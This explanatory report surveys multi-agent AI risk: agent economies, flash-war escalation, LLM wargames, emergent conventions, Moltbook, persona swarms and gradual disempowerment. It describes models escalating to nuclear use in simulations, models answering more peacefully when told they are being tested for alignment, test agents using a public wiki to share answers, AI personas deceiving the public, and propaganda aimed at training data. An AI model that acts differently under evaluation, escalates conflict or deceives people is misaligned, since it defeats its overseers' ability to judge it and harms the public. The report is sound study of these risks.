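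A company that uses a chatbot instead of hiring a clerk changes the employment figures without any agent trading with another, so a change in jobs or pay would not be evidence of an economy of agents, even if AI clearly caused it. The x402 payments that Ling and colleagues counted over 280 days, including the fictitious ones, total less than the United States produces in a minute. That total leaves out agents that pay by card and agents that work together inside one company, where no payment occurs, so nobody knows how large the agent economy is. To detect the effects of interaction, economists would need to compare markets in which only one side or one seller uses agents with markets in which everybody does, similar to the comparison between German petrol stations.

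## Military competition between AI systems

Rival states that let AI run their sensors, drones or cyber defences create a multi-agent system that nobody designed as a whole. Each state buys its own weapons, writes its own instructions for them and keeps both secret. The rivals can't test the combined system in advance because neither will share its software with the other. No court or regulator can halt both armies' systems together, as the futures exchange could when it paused the market for everyone after automated trading got out of hand in May 2010.

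### How a flash war could start

A *flash war* is a conflict that automated forces start or escalate before people understand what is happening. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania compares it with the flash crash. If programs can trigger one another in a tightly regulated market, they could do so even faster on a battlefield, where they face systems built to defeat them.

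Suppose two states, A and B, patrol a disputed strait with automated ships and aircraft. A navigation fault sends one of A's drones over B's waters. B's system classifies it as a scout and points a targeting radar at it. A's system has learned that targeting radar often comes before an attack, so it moves missile boats forward. B's system detects the boats and jams their communications. A's instructions allow a boat to fire if it loses contact with headquarters during an attack, and one boat fires. Every system has followed its instructions, and nobody decided to start a war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes how escalation can arise from a combination of automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information.

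Opposing AI systems react to each other's moves, so the outcome depends on how strongly each one responds. If every response is 1.2 times as forceful as the move before it, the twentieth is 38 times as forceful as the original incident. Systems that respond in a second would reach that point in 20 seconds, whereas commanders who take an hour over each response would take 20 hours and could telephone one another in that time.

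Speed matters mainly because it removes people's chances to stop an escalation. If a person had to approve each of the 20 responses, and had an independent 10% chance of refusing each one, there would be an 88% chance of at least one refusal. But if each response is only 0.8 times as forceful as the last, the twentieth has about 1% of the original force, so automation can also end an incident in 20 seconds.

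The ratio is more likely to exceed one when waiting is dangerous. A state whose missiles can survive a first attack has time to check an alarm, while a state that might lose them has a reason to launch early. Dafoe warned in a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute that AI analysis of satellite images and undersea sensors could change how vulnerable nuclear forces are to a first strike. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) examines how AI-enhanced conventional weapons could cause a conventional war between nuclear powers to turn nuclear without either side intending it.

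Whether people can still intervene also matters. The United Nations University points out that control is hardest when the AI is inside the weapon, such as a cruise missile or a submarine that has lost contact with its base. Nobody can correct an error in such a weapon until the mission is over.

Distance limits how fast a war can go. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so an instant decision to launch saves only part of the time. Flash wars are more plausible where weapons act almost as fast as software decides, as in cyberattacks, jamming and short-range fighting. A flash war could still set off a slower one. For example, if an automated cyberattack accidentally reached a network that controls nuclear weapons, the country attacked might mistake it for the start of a first strike.

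### When automation would calm a crisis

Some military experts think autonomous weapons make escalation less likely, because losing a machine puts less pressure on a government to retaliate than losing soldiers does. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, reports this view but argues that the weapons are destabilising overall. At least one good example supports the experts' view. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

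AI can also give leaders more time in a crisis. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that better early warning and crisis-management tools could offset some of the pressure from faster weapons, or even outweigh it if states adopt the tools soon enough. It still argues that, on balance, AI will make war between great powers somewhat more likely through smaller conflicts in which they back opposing sides. Its reasons include the risk that autonomous weapons will attack a great power's forces by mistake and that false information will make it harder for governments to calm a crisis.

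Better warning of an attack helps only if someone interprets it sensibly. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and correctly reported a false alarm. An automated system set to launch on warning would have launched. Programmers could have given it Petrov's rule, but only if they had anticipated the situation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that Johnson sees a similar problem in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when an AI that assumed its opponents were perfectly rational might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

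Automation is most likely to calm a crisis when both sides' forces can survive a first strike, their systems respond to an attack with less force than was used against them, and people have to approve any escalation. One side can't secure all of these conditions alone, because a state that programs its forces to pause may lose them if its rival's forces don't pause too.

### Language models in simulated wars

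Nobody has watched two AI-run armies face each other in a real crisis, so researchers use wargames. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of a model led eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade deals to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination.

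Rivera and colleagues scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. Every model escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant decline in escalation over the 14 simulated days. GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26 in a scenario that began with no conflict. Every model also built up its military strength. Nuclear attacks were rare, at about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. A version of GPT-4 without safety training launched them in about 7% of its actions. These models are now outdated, but the sudden jumps in escalation that the researchers could not predict remain a concern.

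In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the model whose action had been replaced was told that the move was an accident.

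At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The models had eight ways to make concessions, from a small gesture to surrender, and never chose any of them, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Full nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

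The only game without nuclear use was one in which GPT-5.2 played itself. It lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached threats of all-out nuclear attack and finished within 16 turns. The outcome therefore depended heavily on which models faced each other, which is hard to discover by testing models one at a time.

Deadlines also changed how GPT-5.2 played. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, and its win rate rose from zero without a deadline to 75% with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

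In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found much more restraint when AI players handled a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. When the players chose their own aims, they avoided war, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Once the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the objectives of the game rather than the character of the models. However, they ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list as Payne's did, so they can't tell which difference between the studies mattered.

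*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models without an opponent, asking for single decisions in 151 expert-written scenarios and collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when the acting country was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States, a difference that may partly reflect the two countries' actual policies.

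GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Payne's deadline games lasted 11 turns on average. With a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn, a game of that length would have about a 20% chance of at least one nuclear attack, but GPT-5.2 launched one in every deadline game. More chances to attack therefore can't fully explain the difference. The opponent's moves, the deadline and the rules for winning could each explain part of it, but no experiment has yet separated their effects.

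### What the games can show about real commanders

Language models are poor substitutes for generals in wargames. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on only about half of 21 possible actions, and the models could not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and preferences. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that even a model that mirrored human play would be enough, because real people behave more strangely than such a model allows.

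The rules and the referee also shape the result. In Rivera and colleagues' game, the referee was a copy of GPT-3.5 that described the consequences of every move, so its descriptions helped determine how hostile the simulated world became. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists this kind of escalation and "decision laundering" among five ways such games can fail. Matlin argues that the games are useful for finding faults in AI advisers, but that no armed force should base a plan on such a game without safety evidence that others can audit.

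The games are more informative about AI advisers than about the commanders they advise. A commander under pressure may accept a recommendation with little thought, and Rivera and colleagues note that this would effectively leave the AI in charge. The advice can also change for no good reason. In Jensen and colleagues' study, a model gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Some models recommend a nuclear strike much less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

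Tests may also make AI advisers look more peaceful than they are. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When Chupilkin added a sentence saying that this was a test of their alignment with human values, every model's score dropped and the average fell to 7.3. The chance of winning had been the most important factor for 17 of the models, but with the added sentence, civilian deaths became the most important factor for 12. This doesn't prove that any model was being deceptive, since people also answer differently when they know what an examiner is looking for. But an armed force that tested its adviser this way could badly misjudge the advice it would get in a crisis.

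### What armed forces can already use

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units were using software from the company Swarmer to coordinate small groups of drones in combat. People choose the target, and the drones, often only three, coordinate with each other on when each should strike. The software already makes some decisions that a pilot used to make, but this is far from a fully autonomous army.

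*Decision-support systems* sort information and suggest options to commanders. The best known is the Pentagon's Project Maven, which analyses drone images and video to identify possible targets. These systems are beginning to include language models. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced partnerships with leading AI companies for national security work (cited in *Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026). Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI can still shape the reports and options those people receive.

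Cyber operations probably come closest to meeting the conditions for a flash war, because both attack and defence consist of software. The spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 showed that hackers were already using teams of agents. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that these two newer OpenAI models had both compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show that either model could break into a defended military network.

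Many more groups can afford an attack that costs so little than can afford a missile, so a state may struggle to tell who attacked it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) predicts that it could become impossible to identify an attacker with confidence, and that AI-enabled operations short of open war could turn a small crisis into a large one without the usual steps in between. An automated defence that strikes back within seconds might hit the wrong country.

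### Does competition force states to automate?

Even governments that see these dangers may feel they have no choice. An old saying among historians holds that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology until a rival adopts it and gains an advantage. The group then has to adopt it too or risk losing its resources to the rival. Expecting a war is enough to put governments under this pressure.

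Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. Their government brought gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, though some historians think Japan kept many more guns than this account suggests. Japan's restraint lasted for generations, but only until a stronger power chose to end it. In 1853, the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and Japan soon began to modernise rapidly. The sea probably also helped, as Dafoe's interviewer observed, because a country that shared land borders with powerful neighbours could not have safely fallen so far behind.

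States have sometimes agreed to give up weapons. In 1995 they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them widely. Most states have also renounced biological weapons by treaty, though the Soviet Union signed in 1972 and then secretly built a huge programme. On AI, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, and a declaration on responsible military AI that sixty countries have endorsed. It also proposes an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War rules for avoiding accidents at sea.

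Restraint is easiest when a weapon offers little advantage or when each side can check on the other, and military AI meets neither condition well. Faster defences are useful to almost any army. Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda (2026) discuss a worse incentive in *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI*. An opponent may doubt that a leader would order a nuclear attack, so automating the launch could make the threat more believable by removing the leader's chance to back down. Inspectors can count missiles, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that they cannot verify whether a model would escalate disastrously. Chupilkin's results suggest that a model might also behave better when inspectors are testing it.

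### Ending the rivalry or speeding it up

A singleton would have no outside rival, so its forces could not start a war by misreading one or by striking first. It would also leave nobody able to resist it if it turned cruel or correct it if it made a mistake. Several armed powers can restrain one another, but they have to survive every crisis between them, and automation may leave them less time to respond to each one.

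The transition from many powers to one could be more dangerous than either arrangement. If a state believes that a rival is about to gain a permanent lead, it has a strong motive to attack while it still can, perhaps by sabotaging the rival's data centres. The rival can anticipate this and may automate its defences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. This can happen even if the single-system account is wrong, as long as governments believe that whoever comes second will never get another chance.

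## Culture and public debate among people and AI agents

Usually nobody decides which slang, recipes or political opinions a society will have. Culture, in the broad sense of everything people learn from one another, therefore fits the many-system account more naturally than war does. It changes roughly as species do. People come up with new ideas (*variation*), pass them on (*transmission*), and keep some while forgetting others (*selection*).

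In "Machine culture" (2023), Brinkmann and colleagues argued that AI systems now take part in cultural variation, transmission and selection. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises their argument and gives an example of variation. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, once made a move that it estimated a human had a 1-in-10,000 chance of choosing. It had learned the move by playing against itself, not by imitating people. Chatbots transmit ideas whenever they answer questions, and recommender systems affect which ideas last by choosing which posts and videos people see.

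People can preserve an AI system's ideas after the system is gone. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) compared 15 all-human populations with 15 whose first generation included three AI agents. Each population had five generations of eight members. The AI agents' strategies survived in the later, all-human generations if people rarely discovered them on their own but could easily learn them.

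AI can also make ideas more alike. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) reports a brainstorming study by Meincke and colleagues in which 94% of the toy designs people produced with AI overlapped in concept, compared with none of those people produced alone. When millions of people consult one model, the same weights generate all the replies they receive. People also influence the models, because developers train them partly on human preferences. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop that changes both human and machine culture.

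Agents may develop their own culture. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) argues that they meet the conditions for evolution. They behave differently from one another because they run on different models and have different instructions, and one agent can pick up a behaviour by reading another's writing.

### How agents settle on a convention

A *convention* is an arbitrary pattern of behaviour that a whole group shares, such as greeting people with a handshake. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models would develop conventions without a leader. They used the *naming game*, which works as follows:

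1. A program picks two agents at random from the population.
2. Each agent chooses a name, in this case a letter, from a list. It can see its own last five rounds but not its partner's current choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Both agents remember the result, and the program picks another pair.

Populations of 24 agents choosing among ten letters reached a single convention with all four models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached one. The agents converged even though their instructions didn't mention a wider population and no agent earned anything for group-wide agreement.

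The groups also developed preferences that their members lacked. With only the letters Q and M to choose from, agents running on Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time in their first round, statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third round they picked it 56.3% of the time. The increase came from how the agents reacted to failed matches. After playing M and then Q without a match, an agent next chose M in 85% of cases, but after playing Q and then M without a match, it chose Q in only 45%. This asymmetry made M more common, so agents that chose M matched more often and kept using it. A developer who tested only the agents' first choices would have found no bias.

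Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a population held a convention by adding agents that always used the other letter. In human experiments, a committed minority has needed to make up about 25% of the group to overturn a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

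Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that the conventions were spontaneous. They objected that the rules made agreement almost inevitable, because agents that matched dropped their other options. They also gave the instructions to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and its best strategy, repeating a successful choice. The agents might simply have been reproducing research from their training data.

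In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues pointed out that the models they questioned all answered as if they were playing against one partner. If every agent had stuck with its first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. Memorised research also doesn't easily explain the group's bias or the success of small minorities, and the reply is convincing on those two results. The criticism remains a good reason not to treat such agents as stand-ins for people, but it matters less for predicting what agents will do, since agents in real use have been trained on the same research.

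Later experiments have mostly confirmed the main findings and shown that outcomes depend on the group's size and structure. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six committed agents in a population of 24 completely replaced a convention after 162 interactions. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that the winning convention becomes more predictable as populations grow, and that a group can reverse its members' individual preference. Given a choice between the words "straight" and "gay", a lone Llama agent favoured "straight", but populations of six or more could settle on "gay". In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), agents on networks quickly discarded most of the competing conventions, but only a minority of runs produced a single winner within 400 rounds.

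Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated up to 100,000 agents using recorded response patterns from four models. When any agent could meet any other, large populations based on GPT-4o always settled on "she" over "he". When each agent had only four contacts, populations of 10,000 settled on "he" 95% of the time. A committed minority's position in the network mattered even more. In the most unequal networks, where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% if they had the most contacts, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest contacts.

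Group behaviour can still be predicted despite this. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes how researchers have forecast the behaviour of whole populations by showing one agent many situations and recording its responses. This method also requires knowing which agents will interact with each other.

### Copying on a public wiki

In June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a small German wiki and used it to share answers. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards, so one batch could pass information to the next only through the wiki's pages. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses the public record of 1,201 usernames the agents used.

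The agents copied whatever was in front of them. If a page filled a fifth of the list of recent edits, about a fifth of newcomers chose to write on it. They could call themselves anything, but they built their names from just 256 different pieces, such as "Open", "Agent" and "Scout". Their wording followed a simple rule. If agents have two ways to write something, A and B, then

chance of writing A = *μ*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *μ*<sub>A</sub> − *μ*<sub>B</sub>) × share of A on the page

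Here *μ*<sub>A</sub> is the chance that an agent writes A when the page contains only B, and *μ*<sub>B</sub> is the chance that it writes B when the page contains only A. If both are 5%, and 80% of the examples on a page use A, a newcomer writes A 77% of the time.

When the page conflicted with the latest edits elsewhere, agents followed the page in 72% of cases. As a result, each page of the wiki was fairly consistent, but pages differed from one another. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced most of these patterns with models in which agents only copy and occasionally innovate, without leaders or any preference for better ideas. They conclude that such a population is easy to steer, because the first agents to write set the convention for later ones. The logs don't record what each agent read, so the evidence for copying is statistical.

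### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism and written manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity". Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

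People were behind much of the drama on Moltbook. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled them. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate what agents did on their own from what their owners prompted. Agents normally wake every few hours, so regular posting suggests an agent is running by itself, while irregular posting suggests a person is prompting it. Of 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15% looked autonomous, 55% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

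The timing of posts is an imperfect clue to whether a person is intervening, since a technical fault can also make an agent post irregularly. Even an agent that posts regularly follows its owner's instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set their agents' beliefs, personality and posting habits, and compares the agents to programmable personas.

Studies also disagree about how far the agents influenced one another. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found recognisable posting norms in 130 of 189 communities. When automated posts for trading a digital token flooded the site, agents complained, even in communities that the flood hadn't reached. Popular agents posted more after their biggest success. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents largely ignored feedback and the agents they talked to,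 and that no lasting leaders emerged.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile much of this in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*. Over 18 weeks, the vocabularies of 42 communities steadily diverged, yet long-standing members hardly changed how they wrote. Newcomers tended to join communities whose language already resembled theirs, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer. A community can therefore have a distinctive culture even if its members have learned nothing from each other.

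Lai and colleagues followed the site until June and measured how much agents' posts differed in meaning. On a scale where two unrelated Reddit posts score 100%, a typical Reddit user's posts within a week scored 88%, and a typical Moltbook agent's scored 55%. An agent's posts became about 3% less varied each week over its first four weeks. The evidence that agents became more like one another is weaker, since only 45% of those tracked for at least four weeks moved closer to their peers. Agents that kept producing varied posts tended to have owners who valued originality and supplied fresh material. Lai and colleagues also cite an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which AI-only networks lost variety over time, while mixed networks of people and AI stayed the most diverse.

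The agents on Moltbook imitated one another less than those in the naming game or on the wiki. The naming game rewards agents for matching each other, and on the wiki a note was useful only if the next agent understood it. Moltbook gave agents less reason to agree. They also rarely held a conversation, and two-thirds of the posts in Feng and colleagues' data received no comments. Agents with a shared task and a common record are therefore more likely to develop a strong culture than agents that only share a website.

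### Feigning public agreement

Political campaigners could use AI agents that pass as people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI personas that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a common aim in different styles, and adjust to people's reactions with little human oversight. Older networks of fake accounts repeated the same message on a schedule, which made them easier to detect. A swarm could instead pose as a retired nurse in one forum and a football fan in another, who seem to reach the same opinion independently.

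Fake personas could sway a debate because people often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people in a forum support a proposal. Just over 400 fake supporters would make it look like the majority view. If readers count posts instead of people, and each persona posts ten times as often as a real member, just over 40 would be enough. The crowd's judgement also becomes less informative, since many of its seemingly separate opinions have one source.

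Propaganda may target AI models as well as people. Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network appears to be aimed mainly at the programs that collect text for training AI. If a model learns false claims from these articles, it may repeat them to people who have never seen the sites.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond. Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which people ran, gives reason for caution about assuming they will happen. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI makes such posts easier to write, but that doesn't guarantee that more people will read them.

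Schroeder and colleagues note that deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI) appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Language models have also changed people's firmly held beliefs in laboratory experiments. But neither is evidence that a swarm of AI agents can sway voters, since one person can spread a deepfake, and people in an experiment are asked to read what the model writes.

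Crude flooding is fairly easy to stop. On Moltbook, four accounts once wrote 32% of all comments, but their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened. But known campaigns are a biased sample, because the most convincing swarms would be the hardest to find. An effect too small for a study to detect could also matter. In an election with a million voters and a margin of 5,000, the result would reverse if just over 2,500 people, or 0.25% of voters, changed sides. A survey of 10,000 people has a margin of error of about one percentage point.

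Someone who runs fake accounts may still achieve their purpose after getting caught. If people learn that many accounts are fake, they may stop trusting real ones, and a politician can dismiss genuine critics as bots.

### Agents that speak for real citizens

AI could also help more people take part in public debate. Schroeder and colleagues note that openly labelled assistants could help citizens who lack time or don't speak the dominant language well. A parent with two jobs can't attend every planning meeting, but an agent could read the documents, point out the parts that affect the family, and submit comments that the parent approves. Unlike a fake persona, it would have one real person behind it, and the other participants would know that.

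The best-known trial used AI to mediate between citizens, not to represent them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups in Britain wrote down their views on a political question. One model drafted several joint statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The group then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The preference is modest, but an AI mediator can serve thousands of groups at once.

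Representation is harder because the agent has to stay faithful when its owner isn't watching. Feng and colleagues compared what Moltbook agents wrote with the interests in their profiles. They set a similarity threshold that 5% of random pairings would pass, and only 5.8% of posts and 11% of comments passed it. This is a bad sign for anyone who hopes to describe their politics in a few lines and leave the rest to an agent, although a short profile is a poor guide to everything an agent might reasonably discuss.

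An agent that conforms too readily would also weaken minority views. If 40 of 100 citizens oppose a plan, and each of their agents has a 30% chance of adopting the majority's position during the discussion, an average of 28 objections would remain. Officials would see more agreement than there was among the citizens, even though nobody had tried to deceive them.

Citizens with worse agents may not realise what they are losing. In Anthropic's market, employees whose agents ran on the weaker model got worse prices but hardly noticed. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) takes this as a warning for everything people delegate to agents, and adds that people without an agent could lose out too. In a study by Laurito and colleagues, AI assistants choosing between comparable products or academic papers tended to favour the ones that a language model had described. If a government used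 similar assistants to sort letters from the public, people who wrote their own letters could be at a disadvantage.

Baronchelli is mainly concerned with the rules that develop among agents. He borrows from Thomas Hobbes the idea that a representative's promise binds the person who authorised the representative. This idea applies to a single bargain or vote. But thousands of agents dealing with one another will also settle on standard terms, and on what counts as a serious proposal, just as the agents in the naming game settled on a letter. No citizen authorised those terms. A person who objects to them can change one agent's instructions, but that agent will still have to deal with all the others on the old terms. It may also be unclear which official or company has the power to change the terms.

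## How changes in the economy, war, culture and politics reinforce one another

People who lose influence in one part of society often try to win it back through another. Workers whose wages fall can vote for higher taxes on the rich, and citizens whose government ignores them can strike or try to change public opinion. These remedies would work less well if AI reduced people's influence everywhere at once. This could happen through *gradual disempowerment*, a step-by-step loss of human influence as institutions come to depend less on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that this loss could happen, and could become permanent, without any AI system trying to seize power.

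### Why institutions serve people

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them on course in two ways. They make deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and they supply labour and thought that the institutions can't do without.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, both kinds of influence shrink.
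4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one domain makes losses in the others more likely.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a post about reactions to the paper, Kulveit summarises the central claim: civilisation serves people mostly because they are useful to it, so we should expect it to serve them less well once their thinking is no longer useful.

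People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas profit from supplying it, and because the buyers earn wages from their own work. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would disappear and companies would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. People might get little warning of this from wages. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every task.

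States also depend on people. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator relies on police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Military rivalry already pushes states to automate their forces. As a side effect, it could remove this check on governments, because an automated army built to deter a foreign enemy can also be used at home and contains fewer people who might disobey.

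Culture's dependence on people is less obvious. Ideas have needed people to believe them and pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them. An ideology that AI systems could also spread might survive however much it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild example of AI helping to preserve a pattern of behaviour. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became emotional or hostile. Users posted the conversations, which ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1, could then behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

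People might not feel this as a loss, because they could grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. They distinguish it from *absolute* disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Dependence on AI is not enough to establish either kind, since people routinely delegate decisions and keep the power to take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

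The first step may overestimate how well existing institutions serve people. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* points out that the argument relies on institutions serving people well enough for mistakes to get corrected. If institutions already serve people badly, people have less influence to lose but are also less able to defend it.

### Why one domain may not rescue another

One objection to the fifth step is that states regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these same influences can also cause harm. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. AI may already be strengthening the link between corporate wealth and political influence. According to *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), the cost of training and running AI has concentrated capital,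 which gives technology companies more reason to seek *regulatory capture*, or influence over the officials who are supposed to regulate them.

Protecting people from harm in one area can also weaken their position in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI companies. People can buy food again, but they now depend on the government for their income, and it no longer needs their taxes, which were one of its main reasons to listen to them. A government that wanted to silence critics could threaten to stop their payments. Regulating AI-made culture carries a similar risk, because officials who decide what counts as harmful persuasion also gain power over what citizens hear.

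*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, describes institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it, which gives their staff less practice. If an AI decides 95% of benefit claims, new officials see only 5% of the cases their predecessors saw, and eventually nobody is expert enough to dispute the AI's decisions. Officials may still keep their formal authority. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) adds that some of that authority can pass to the companies that provide the models.

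### A toy example of the loop

An example with invented figures shows why the strength of these links matters. Suppose people start with 100 points of economic influence and 100 of political influence, and AI reduces their economic influence by 10 points. For each economic point they lose, they also lose 0.9 political points, because politicians listen less to people with less money. For each political point they lose, they then lose another 0.8 economic points, because new laws favour the owners of AI.

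The first 10 points lead to a loss of 9 in politics, which leads to a further loss of 7.2 in the economy, then 5.2, then 3.7, and so on. One trip around the loop multiplies a loss by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the total economic loss is

10 × (1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + …) = 10 / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 36

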